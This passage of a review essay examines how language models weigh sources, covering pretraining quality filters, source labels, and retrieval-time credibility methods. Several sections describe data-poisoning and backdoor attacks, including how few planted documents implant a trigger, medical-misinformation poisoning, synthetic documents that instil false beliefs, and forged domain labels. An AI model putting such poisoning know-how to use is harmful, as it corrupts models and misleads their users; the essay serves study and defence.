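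The most important test for source weighting checked whether the filter gave higher scores to articles from news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated as more factually reliable. It compared the scores of about 9,900 articles from outlets with high ratings and about 7,700 from outlets with low ones. The scores of the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.085) on a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions.

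With so many articles, the test would have detected even a modest difference. It compares the shares of articles from reliable and unreliable outlets that fall below each score, and measures the largest gap between them. For samples of this size, a p-value of 0.085 corresponds to a largest gap of about 1.9 percentage points, so the filter would have removed almost the same share of articles from both groups at any cutoff.

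The ratings apply to whole outlets, so the test doesn't directly compare true articles with false ones. But Gururangan and colleagues give examples of false articles with high scores. One, from en-volve.com, claimed that the German government was starving unvaccinated people to death by having shops refuse to sell them food. It scored 0.93. Another, from censored.news, began with official statistics on American births and then claimed that members of a global elite want to reduce the population. It scored 0.98.

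Under GPT-3's rule for keeping pages, those scores give the two articles a 54% and an 84% chance of entering the training text. A cheerful profile of a graduating student, with advice to stay awake in class and hand in homework, scored 0.001, which gives it a 0.2% chance. The original filter may have scored the three pieces somewhat differently, but it used the same kind of evidence.

That evidence can't show whether a statement is true. Replacing "Paris" with "Copenhagen" in an article about the capital of France changes a few word counts but not the style or most of the vocabulary. The filter also did poorly by other standards of quality. It scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and drama lower than amateur fan fiction. On 12,100 essays from an English exam, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. They depended far more on the topic, averaging 0.74 for essays about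 advertising and 0.05 for essays about group travel.

### Filters that score factual accuracy

A newer filter includes factual accuracy among its criteria. In *Edu-QuRating*, Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026) wanted to select teaching material from web pages that had already passed an educational filter. They gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, pairs of excerpts and asked which was better on a given criterion. For factual accuracy, the instructions covered correctness, precision, consistency and the absence of unsupported claims.

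Running a large model on hundreds of millions of pages would cost too much. The team therefore trained a smaller model to reproduce the judgements by giving every text a score. If texts i and j have scores s_i and s_j, the predicted probability that GPT-4.1-mini prefers j is

$$P(j\text{ preferred to }i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_j-s_i)}}.$$

The difference between the scores is therefore the log-odds of the preference, so a difference of 2.20 means a 90% chance that GPT-4.1-mini prefers the higher-scoring text. On pairs that the team had held back from training, the best scoring model picked the same text as GPT-4.1-mini 91.7% of the time, averaged over six criteria. (The match with the accuracy of the rebuilt GPT-3 filter is a coincidence.)

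This measures agreement with another model rather than accuracy. If GPT-4.1-mini rates texts higher for repeating a common misconception, the smaller model can reach high agreement by learning to do the same. The scores are also relative. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no score marks the point where texts become accurate enough to use. If every text in a collection promotes a quack cure, a filter that keeps the higher-scoring half will still keep texts that promote quack cures.

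The scoring model has 1.3 or 4 billion parameters, depending on the version. It reads at most 512 tokens and doesn't look anything up. It may detect some errors using information from its training. It may also learn what accurate writing usually looks like, which would give it a milder form of the GPT-3 filter's weakness. Researchers could find out by having people check a sample of high-scoring and low-scoring pages, as Dong and colleagues did for their website scores.

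Garrod and colleagues trained small language models on a mixed corpus, using their scores to choose the general web text. These models had higher average accuracy on nine benchmarks than otherwise matched models whose general web text came from FineWeb-Edu. However, the team made only one training run for each comparison, and the gains were concentrated in particular tasks. The results are encouraging for the method as a whole but are weak evidence that selecting for factual accuracy makes a model more accurate.

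### What filtering gains and costs

Developers filter training text because it usually improves test scores. Garrod and colleagues cite the original FineWeb-Edu study, in which models trained on educational pages scored higher on tests of knowledge and reasoning than models trained on unfiltered web text. A developer with a limited budget can't train on everything, so it is better to choose text from which a model learns more per page.

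But filtering too aggressively can make a model worse. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), Leo Gao applied a GPT-3-style filter at several strengths. The weakest setting discarded 41% of documents and the strongest 93%. He processed more raw text at the stronger settings so that every model trained on the same amount, 40 gigabytes. Aggressive filtering still made the models worse at various tasks. Gao suggested that the reason was Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once people select for it. The filter's score is a rough guide to useful text, but the pages with the highest scores may share only superficial features with the curated examples.

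Filtering may be unnecessary with enough computing power. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. Models of different sizes were trained on the full sample and on each filtered version, often with many repetitions of the text. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the full sample. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the full sample than on any filtered version.

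Mohri and colleagues added pages whose words they had shuffled into random order. With long enough training, a larger model of 330 million parameters did better with these pages than without them, unless they outnumbered normal pages by eight to one. The shuffled pages probably helped because they still contained information. For example, "France" and "Paris" still appear together in a scrambled sentence about the capital of France.

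Any practical benefit from skipping filtering is a long way off. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on their whole 240-trillion-token collection would beat training on text selected by one standard filter at around 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite, and ten times the level projected by 2030 in a forecast they mention. They also measured mainly how well the models predicted other text, so their result does not show that unfiltered training leads to more accurate answers.

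False statements are a different problem from junk. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn the wrong capital of France if it is trained on "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough. They argue that such text is fairly rare. To check this, they searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer.

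| Subject | Supporting pages per question | Contradicting pages per question |
|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

Even in medical genetics, which has the lowest ratio of the four subjects, pages supporting the right answer outnumber pages contradicting it by twelve to one. If the model's probabilities matched those shares, it would give the right answer a 92% probability without source weighting. But exam questions have settled answers that textbooks and encyclopaedias repeat. The ratios are probably much worse for rumours, miracle cures and questions that only pranksters have discussed, and a developer would most want source weighting to help with these.

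Training on bad text may also be useful. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kenneth Li and others, who argue that pretraining on toxic text, such as insults and hate speech, gives a model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which makes toxic behaviour easier to remove in later training. This supports the earlier point that a model may need to have read some satire to recognize it, but only by analogy, because falsehood, unlike toxicity, often isn't visible in the wording.

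Mohri and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from a 2024 study by Allen-Zhu and Li, which found in experiments with artificial data that junk text greatly reduced how much knowledge a model could store. The two results are compatible if junk uses up capacity that small models need and large ones can spare. A developer might also keep the bad text but show the model where it came from.

### Planted text

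In data poisoning, unlike the cases discussed so far, someone plants text to shape the behavior or beliefs of a model trained on it. Planting pages for a live search system to find is a separate problem. Poisoning is a hard case for source weighting because very little planted text may be enough.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes what were then the largest experiments on poisoning during pretraining. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. The intended behaviour here was to produce gibberish after the trigger.

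The attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250 at every model size. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would have made large models harder to poison.

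The team found the same pattern with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. They also found it in fine-tuning, where a finished model is trained further on a smaller set of text, even when the amount of clean text grew a hundredfold. Further pretraining on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The team did not test whether backdoors survive all the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

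These experiments planted triggers rather than false beliefs. A rare trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else, so nearly all the text showing what follows it comes from the planted documents. By the earlier arithmetic, the planted continuation then gets nearly all the probability at any weight above zero. The proportions of planted and honest text should matter more for a false claim about a well-known drug, because thousands of honest pages also discuss the drug.

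Thinning out a source therefore protects much less than removing it. If a website contains 250 planted documents and a developer keeps one page in ten, about 25 planted documents remain, fewer than the 100 that failed. If the site contained 2,500, about 250 would remain, which was enough in every model that Souly and colleagues tested. An attacker who planted ten times as many documents could therefore still succeed if the site were thinned out, but removing the site would remove all of them.

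Multiplying the loss by 0.1 instead of dropping pages may protect the model even less, because all 250 poisoned documents stay in the training text, each with a smaller effect. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned text to learn a backdoor, and a lower weight doesn't reduce how many such steps occur. They did not test weighted training, so neither version of the argument is safe to rely on.

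Removing a source only helps if the developer knows which one to remove, and attackers can tamper with trusted sources too. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text in a training corpus. A high mixture weight then helps the attacker, because at GPT-3's weights the model would have trained on a sentence planted in Wikipedia more than three times on average.

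The closest evidence on false beliefs comes from medicine. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, found that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens in The Pile, a widely used public training corpus, with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors. In the corpus used for Souly's biggest model, that share would be 2.6 million tokens, about six times as many as the 250 documents contained.

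Most of the medical content in The Pile comes from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, according to the study's supplement, so the corpus was vulnerable even though a good source dominated its medical text. The attack targeted particular medical topics, so misinformation probably made up a much larger share of the text on those topics than of the whole corpus. Alber and colleagues describe the dose as a percentage, so their main result can't show whether a fixed number of documents is enough to instill false beliefs, as it is for triggers. They also proposed a screening method that could catch around nine-tenths of the harmful content, according to Hackster's *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*.

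## Teaching a model through source labels which text to believe

A developer can label each text with its source and let the model learn how much to rely on each source, instead of filtering text out. If pages from one website keep agreeing with the rest of the corpus, a model that relies on them will predict other pages better, so training could lead it to rely on them more. Allen-Zhu and Li's study of junk text, mentioned earlier, is somewhat encouraging. According to Gao and colleagues, the models in that study memorized more of the useful documents when a special token preceded each one.

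But a label can help a model predict text without changing what it believes. In the earlier example, fifty forum pages gave a false date and three encyclopaedia pages gave the right one. Without labels, the model has to split its probability between the two dates, and its average loss on the date can't fall below 0.22 nats. With labels, it can reduce that loss to zero by learning to give the false date after "forum" and the right one after "encyclopaedia". If someone then asks for the date without a label and the model falls back on the overall shares, it still gives the false date a probability of 94%.

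Labels act as source weights only if the model prefers the encyclopaedia's answer even when the question has no label. The researchers say a model internalizes a text when it treats the content as true in answering later questions, so the model must internalize the encyclopaedia's pages more than the forum's.

### Random tags as sources

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a source's past record could have this effect. It used random six-character strings, or tags, as sources because a pretrained model has already read opinions about real websites, which would have confounded the test.

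Their data covered 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each on matters such as occupation, nationality and date of birth. A random alias replaced each person's name. A definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag and "xyz" the alias. Definitions and questions were separate training examples, so the model had to connect them itself. The team used Pythia, a pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters that already knew something about people like Cleopatra, and fine-tuned it in two stages:

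1. The model trained on questions, answers and definitions together. For 1,000 people, the definitions carried a "good" tag and always fitted the answers. If the good tag said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". For another 1,000 people, the definitions carried a "bad" tag and never fitted the answers.
2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, 320 with the good tag and 320 with the bad one. There were no questions about these aliases, so nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently.

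The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases. The new definitions were all consistent with the correct answers, whichever tag they had, but averaged over 20 runs, the model still did better on the aliases that had come with the good tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call such differences "small but significant". The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, although the model got fewer of those questions right overall.

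The model learned to predict the text of the bad tag's definitions about as well as the others, since its training loss was almost the same for both kinds. The difference appeared only when it had to use the definitions. The team calls this implicit meta-learning because ordinary training had changed how much the model learned from each source, without anyone designing it to do so.

The effect depended on how consistently each tag marked true or false definitions. When half of each tag's definitions matched the training answers, the tag made no difference. When 95% of the good tag's definitions matched and 95% of the bad tag's did not, the model internalized the good tag's few false definitions more than the bad tag's few true ones, even though the training answers about those aliases contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones. This is the usual weakness of source weighting,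 which favors errors from sources with a good reputation over true statements from sources with a bad one.

The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters. It also appeared in Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Results were less clear for T5, a 3-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. T5 seemed to show no effect in two-stage training on a second dataset, about films, books and other works. All these models are small by current standards, and all the training text was artificial. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say the effect has yet to be reproduced with the data used to train real models.

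### A tag with no record

The second stage also included 320 definitions with a tag that the model had never seen. When the researchers asked for the names behind the aliases, the model did better with the new tag than with the good one, although one would expect it to trust the new tag less than the good one and more than the bad one.

The team says it is unsure how to explain this. Perhaps the first stage mainly taught the model to discount the bad tag, but that would explain only why the new tag beat the bad one. The order of training seems to matter, because when the team combined the two stages into one, the model internalized the good tag's definitions more than the new tag's.

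The two-stage result would be a serious weakness if it carried over to real websites. Developers often train a finished model further on newer text, which includes sites that did not exist before. If the model believed an unknown site at least as much as a proven one, a discredited publisher could regain credibility by registering a new domain. NewsGuard leaves an unfamiliar site unrated until someone has examined it.

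### How a record could change learning

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two possible mechanisms, which are compatible. One concerns gradients. The gradient of an example's loss points in the direction in which changing the parameters would raise that loss fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. Write g_D for the gradient of a definition, g_Q for the gradient of a question about the same alias, and η for the size of the training step. In the simplest form of training, a step on the definition changes the loss on the question by approximately

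$$\Delta \ell_Q \approx -\eta\, g_D\cdot g_Q.$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model can memorize the definition without getting any better at answering the question. After the first stage, the gradients of good-tag definitions were more closely aligned with those of their questions than those of bad-tag definitions were. This was true of aliases the model had not yet trained on.

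Training in small batches is known to favour aligned gradients. The effect weakened with larger batches and effectively disappeared when each step used the whole dataset. But the model also got worse at everything else, so this doesn't prove that small batches cause the effect.

The other possible mechanism is retrieval, in which the model stores definitions from the two tags slightly differently and learns to use only one set when it answers. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to use the model's internal activity during a question to predict which tag had defined the alias. The classifier did no better than chance when definitions were in the usual word order, so the model probably doesn't recall a definition's source and then use or ignore the definition accordingly.

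That would make it even harder to remove a page's influence after training. If the model keeps no usable record of where each claim came from, a developer who discovers that a trusted website has been publishing lies may be unable to find and remove the claims the model learned from it.

### Web domains in pretraining

Gao and colleagues tested labels on real web text at a larger scale. Their method, metadata conditioning then cooldown (MeCo), showed the model each document's web domain until the last tenth of pretraining. The loss covered only the document, so the model never had to predict the domain.

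A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% after the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third. A model that saw labels throughout, with no plain text at the end, averaged only 50.3% on questions without labels.

These tests mostly cover science, common sense and general knowledge, and don't measure whether the model believes better sources. The most relevant one is TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Labels raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5, but the ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens reached 37.8, so most of the gain could come from learning more per page. Gao and colleagues also trained each model only once, though they argue that scores would vary little between runs.

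They then changed the labels to find out which part of the information mattered:

| Label in front of each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Ending of the domain, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Domain | 56.7 |
| Full web address | 56.8 |
| Random code for each domain | 56.7 |
| Short topic written by a language model | 56.6 |

Random codes worked as well as domains. A code such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0" contains no information about a source's reputation, so the gain must come from the labels marking which documents belong together, not from what the model learned elsewhere about Wikipedia or 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts.

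This doesn't rule out learned trust, since the tags in Krasheninnikov's experiment were meaningless too. A model can learn that pages with a certain code tend to agree with other pages, just as the model in that experiment learned that the good tag's definitions fitted the answers. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may give priority to useful groups of documents, or that grouping may simply help it organize what it reads, without judging each group's quality. The result for topics favours the second, simpler explanation, because a label like "technology leader biography" describes a page's subject and gives little information about who wrote it or how careful they were. The team did not test either explanation directly.

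### Naming a website in the prompt

Once a model has trained with domain labels, a user can put one in front of a question. Gao and colleagues compared 4chan with Fact Monster, a trivia site. The scores below are percentages of correct answers when the prompt contained no worked examples:

| Website named in the prompt | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
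| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| 4chan | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| Fact Monster | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the same model scored 7.3 points higher with the trivia site's name than with 4chan's, so it must have learned something that distinguishes them. But trivia sites, unlike message boards, are full of questions followed by correct answers. Some of the gain probably comes from this format, which suits the test, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of trust alone.

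The effect of the labels is also evidence that the model has learned what different sources tend to say. When 4chan's name comes before the question, the model's answers move towards those one might find there. Without a label, the model scored closer to the 4chan result than to the Fact Monster result on three of the four tests. A developer who wants careful answers by default may therefore have to put a suitable label in every prompt, or train the model further to answer as its better sources would.

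### A second study of labels

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared three kinds of label under the same conditions: the full web address, a score from 0 to 5 for educational value, and one of 576 combinations of topic and format. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, alternating labeled and unlabeled text throughout training in a ratio of nine to one.

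Only the web addresses made training faster. The model with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the ordinary model's average after 100 billion, a larger reduction than in Gao's study. But the gain depended on the prompt. With five worked examples before each question, the address-trained model averaged 47.8% on nine tests, compared with 46.7% for the ordinary model. With no examples, it averaged 46.9%, compared with 46.7%. Fan and colleagues suggest that a longer prompt helps the model infer what kind of text it is reading.

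The educational score is the closest either study came to giving the model a rating of each document, and it did not help. Models with that label averaged 46.6% with worked examples and 45.8% without them. Adding the score to the web address lowered the average with examples from 47.8% to 46.1%, cancelling the address's benefit. This is only weak evidence against reliability labels, because educational value isn't accuracy and a filter had already removed the least educational pages. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that putting a NewsGuard score in front of each page would work better than the site's name.

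Fan and colleagues also trained a model using Gao's method and found no improvement over ordinary training. They cite differences in data, models and test software as possible reasons. Their topic labels didn't help either, but these were broad categories, whereas Gao's were phrases written for each page. Web addresses helped in some form in both studies, but it is unclear how much they help and when.

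### What models learn about news brands

Models can also learn about sources without added labels, because people name newspapers and argue about them on the web. The image-reading model that ranked news outlets for Liao and Cao is an example. Liao and Cao also tested how an outlet's brand combined with an article's content. They wrote two versions of the same facts, one citing named people and public records and the other using anonymous sources and sensational wording, and showed each version under well-regarded and poorly regarded mastheads.

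The model rated a sensational article under a respected news brand at +1.58 in log-odds, and a well-sourced article under a poorly regarded brand at −1.00. The brand influenced ratings about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the sourcing did. Yet the model could tell the two versions apart. When Liao and Cao asked it whether the article cited specific sources, its answers depended almost entirely on the text.

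Better sourcing raised the rating by about the same amount under both kinds of masthead, 3.29 for the respected brands and 3.21 for the others. This is consistent with the Bayesian formula, which adds evidence about the source to evidence about the content. It remains unclear whether the brand has too much weight. Liao and Cao treat its influence as a failure, but they asked whether the page was "a credible, trustworthy news source", and a masthead is very relevant to that. The result would be more worrying if they had asked whether the story was true.

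The brand outweighed the sourcing in five of the seven models tested, and the ratio of the brand's effect to the sourcing's effect ranged from 0.44 to 3.44 across all seven. An author's name or a quoted authority did not outweigh the sourcing in any of them. Larger models generally rated the brands further apart, but training data seems to matter too, since two models of about 7 billion parameters had gaps of 10.9 and 2.3 between their highest-rated and lowest-rated outlets.

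These priors probably come partly from what people write about newspapers, as Yang and Menczer suggested for text models. In Krasheninnikov's experiment, by contrast, the model could judge a tag only by its record. A model that learns from reputation will also learn unfair reputations. The model that Liao and Cao studied most closely rated the Daily Mail positively, at +1.48, although Media Bias/Fact Check rates its credibility low.

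### Beliefs from invented documents

A model that applies such priors when it rates a page may not apply them when it learns from one. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 believe 24 false claims, which ranged from plausible recent events to gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square. For each claim, another language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that assumed it was true. The team then fine-tuned Llama on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

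The models came to hold many of the false beliefs deeply. One false fact was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers tested it indirectly, for example by asking for smart oven code or an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintenance. The fine-tuned models generally used their false facts in such tasks. They also defended these facts in debates with another model, and mostly kept to them when told that they had just been trained on something false.

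Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were brittle. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The probability that the original model had assigned to the false answer also predicted much of the variation in success.

They then changed the apparent sources. In one version of the documents, they replaced every invented person and institution with a real and respected one. In another they used believable fictional ones, and in a third they named no affiliations. Belief in the false facts was about equally strong in all three. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the reason is unclear.

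This is important evidence against the hope that large models already weigh sources as they learn. It doesn't contradict the experiment with tags, because the names in Slocum's documents had no record of being right or wrong during the fine-tuning. The documents also agreed with one another, and by the earlier arithmetic, even a large difference in weight has little effect when almost nothing in the text disagrees. But an organized disinformation campaign would try to create those conditions, with many documents making the same plausible claim and few pages denying it.

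Slocum's team also put the same short marker in front of every invented document. The model still used the false facts in ordinary conversation, although it could in principle have learned that text after the marker describes a different world. Labeling text is therefore not a reliable way to keep its claims out of a model's other responses.

### Useful for prediction or true

A more basic objection to learning trust from labels is that training rewards the model for relying on a source that helps predict other text, and this favors true sources only where the other text is mostly true. Krasheninnikov's experiment can't separate truth from usefulness for prediction, because no fact outside the training text determines whether "xyz" means Cleopatra. The good tag was reliable only in the sense that the definitions it marked agreed with the questions.

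A simple model shows when the two come apart. Suppose that a source gives the true answer to yes/no questions with probability a, and that a fraction t of the other pages on the subject give the true answer. If the source's errors are unrelated to theirs, it agrees with a randomly chosen page with probability

$$at+(1-a)(1-t).$$

If a source's accuracy rises by 0.1, the share of other pages it agrees with changes by 0.1 × (2t − 1), where t is the share of those pages that are correct. Agreement therefore rises with accuracy only if t is above one half. In medical genetics, Mohri and colleagues found twelve supporting pages for every contradicting one, so t is about 0.92. A source with 95% accuracy then agrees with 88% of other pages, and one with 60% accuracy agrees with 58%, so training would favour the more accurate source. If 70% of pages repeat a false rumour, t is 0.3. The more accurate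 source then agrees with only 32% of other pages and the less accurate one with 46%, so training would favour the less accurate source.

Slocum's results fit both cases. Nearly all other text about gravity is right, and the false belief about it stayed brittle. Where earlier text contradicted the false claim less, consistent documents were enough to make the model believe it. The team also improved a set of flawed documents one feature at a time. Making them agree better with the false story, or state it more directly, strengthened belief substantially, while making them more realistic helped much less. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn of the same danger in real corpora, where conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings can support one another and so look reliable.

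The objection is weaker if trust carries over from one subject to another. An encyclopaedia can prove accurate on birth dates and chemistry, where most text is right, and the model may then internalize what the encyclopaedia says about a rumour. The second stage of the tag experiment worked this way, since the model had no other evidence about the new aliases. This is an advantage over counting pages, but it also leads the model to trust a source that is accurate on easy subjects and wrong on others. A more direct test would train a model on real text in which a labeled source was right and most other pages were wrong, then check which answer the model gave without a label.

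### Forged labels

A label also helps only if it is genuine, and anyone can type a web address into a prompt. Gao and colleagues chose a suitable address for each of their ten tests, including factquizmaster.com, which did not exist. The average score of the model trained with source labels rose from 56.7% to 57.2%, while an ordinary model's rose by only 0.1 points. The invented site had no record, so the model must have responded to the words in its name. A seller of quack cures could exploit the same weakness with a domain name that sounded medical. Similarly, a sensational story under a copied masthead would get the respected news brand's positive rating.

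A label that a model always takes as a sign of truth would be even more dangerous. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) deliberately built one in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* so that researchers could test how models behave under false beliefs. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on documents about thousands of false facts, placing a marked field that stated the fact before each document. The model learned to accept whatever the field contained. When asked simple questions about false facts absent from its training, it used the fact as its own knowledge in 86% of responses, up from 9%. The beliefs were weaker than Slocum's when a user pushed back, but anyone able to write in that field could still have changed many of the model's answers.

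Forging a domain in the training text is harder, because the program that collects the pages records where it found them. An attacker would need to place text on a trusted site, as people can on Wikipedia. Using random codes instead of domains could protect the prompt. The codes worked as well as real domains in Gao's experiment, contain no words for a model to misread, and are hard to guess if the developer keeps them secret. They would not protect against a trusted site that begins to publish falsehoods, and the experiment with the unseen tag does not show that a model would be cautious about a code it had never seen.

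## Weighing sources that disagree when the model answers

A search on a disputed question often returns pages that contradict one another, and a model that answers from them has to decide how to handle the conflict. Developers can drop documents with low credibility scores, tell the model each document's score, reduce the attention it pays to low-scored documents, or get an answer from each source and take a weighted vote. All four methods need scores, which published work has taken from human judgement, search rankings, other language models and comparisons between sources.

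### Dropping documents

The simplest way to exclude poor documents is to rank them too low in the search results to reach the model. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that adjusts each document's search score using a reliability value, which the developers set by hand for each type of source. In a test on 120 health documents, the share of the top five results that were relevant rose from 48% to 72%. But the rate at which the system retrieved deliberately misleading documents fell only from 0.32 to 0.28.

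Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, let the search engine supply the scores. They treat a document's rank as a sign of its reliability, because search companies have spent more than two decades making it hard to cheat one's way to the top. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers the question from each of the top ten documents separately. Documents that only produce "I don't know" drop out.
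2. A classifier trained to recognize contradictions compares every pair of answers.
3. A program finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If several sets are equally large, it picks the one with the higher-ranked documents.
4. The model answers the question again from that set alone.

The team tested this with malicious documents that told the model what to answer. Without a defence, Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, got 64% of questions about recent news right. That fell to 13% when the last of the ten documents was malicious. With the new method, it scored 70% without an attack and 68% with one.

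This method uses rank only to break ties. If the top two documents are right and three lower ones repeat the same false claim, the three form the largest set and the program discards the correct ones. Shen and colleagues prove that, with enough documents, the chosen set very probably contains no malicious ones, but the proof assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and that the classifier rarely makes mistakes.

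The version for longer lists gives rank more influence. It draws 20 samples of two documents each from the top 50. Each document is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one above it, so the first is about 175 times as likely to be drawn as the last. With GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, accuracy on the news questions stayed at 77% when the last document was malicious and fell to 69% when the first was. Trusting a rank that an attacker had obtained therefore lowered accuracy by roughly eight points.

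### Showing the model a score

A developer who doubts the scores may prefer to keep every document and put a label beside each one. Models often make poor use of such labels without special training. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, therefore trained models to use them, a method they call credibility-aware generation:

1. A search program scored how well each document or sentence matched a question, and the team turned the scores into labels of high, medium or low credibility.
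2. GPT-3.5 received the question, the labeled documents and the correct answer, and wrote an explanation of the answer that drew on both the documents' content and their labels.
3. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models to produce these explanations from the questions and labeled documents.

The labels in training measured relevance, not reliability. In the tests they could also reflect a document's age and source. If R is the relevance and S the reliability of the source, each from 1 (low) to 3 (high), T the document's age and τ a time limit that depends on the question, then the label is

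$$\min\big(\max(R-\lfloor T/\tau\rfloor,\,1),\;S\big).$$

The label is never higher than the source's reliability, so a recent and highly relevant article from an unreliable source still gets a 1.

The test closest to source weighting used 480 multiple-choice questions about the news. For each question, the model read real reporting along with fake articles that language models had written to support a wrong option. When three-quarters of the articles were fake, Mistral 7B scored 20.4% without labels rating the sources, below the 25% expected from guessing. Labels raised the score to 31.5%, and labels with training raised it to 61.3%. The researchers knew which articles were fake when they set the ratings, so the result shows what a model can do with good information about its sources.

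Replacing the search program's labels with perfect ones on three other sets of questions raised the accuracy of the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama model by an average of 14.4 percentage points. These labels again measured relevance, but mistakes about reliability could lower accuracy just as much.

Pan and colleagues argue that labeling documents is safer than dropping them, because a document with a mistakenly low label can still contribute. Most of their evidence compares their fine-tuned models with models that never had the training. They also fine-tuned a Llama model on the same questions without labels or explanations, which allows a closer comparison. On the fake-news test, that model scored 40.8% with low-labeled documents removed, while the credibility-trained model of the same size scored 44.2% with all the documents. This advantage is much smaller than the one over models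 without that training, and the explanations may account for some of it.

### Reducing attention

A model can ignore a label in its prompt. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead changes how the model processes the text. Language models use components called attention heads to combine information from different tokens. For each token it processes, a head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it has access to, and tokens with larger weights contribute more to the result. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 1,024 heads.

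CrAM (credibility-aware attention modification) works as follows:

1. It puts the documents' credibility scores on a scale from 0 to 1. A document with score s gets the value (s − s_min)/(s_max − s_min), where s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest scores among the documents. The question and instructions get 1.
2. It looks for the heads that matter most, using 100 questions for which one document is known to be false. It blocks each head's attention to that document in turn and measures how much the probability of the false answer falls.
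3. When the model answers a new question, CrAM multiplies the weights in the most influential heads by the documents' values, then rescales them to add up to 1.

Suppose three documents have scores of 10, 5.5 and 1, and an attention head gives each document a weight of 0.3 and the question a weight of 0.1. The scores are first converted to a scale from 0 to 1, which makes them 1, 0.5 and 0. Multiplying each document's weight by its converted score gives 0.3, 0.15 and 0, while the question stays at 0.1. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the best document gets 55% of the head's attention, the second 27%, the worst none, and the question 18%.

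Deng and colleagues gave models four Wikipedia passages and one fake news article that GPT-3.5 had written to support a wrong answer. They compared several ways of using the scores on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The figures are percentages of exactly correct answers:

| What the model read | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 50.4 | 55.7 |
| Four Wikipedia passages | 62.5 | 64.3 |
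| The passages and the fake article | 28.0 | 36.8 |
| The same, with GPT-3.5's scores in the prompt | 20.5 | 49.5 |
| The same, without low-scored documents | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| The same, with CrAM and GPT-3.5's scores | 56.2 | 62.2 |
| The same, with CrAM and perfect scores | 59.9 | 64.4 |

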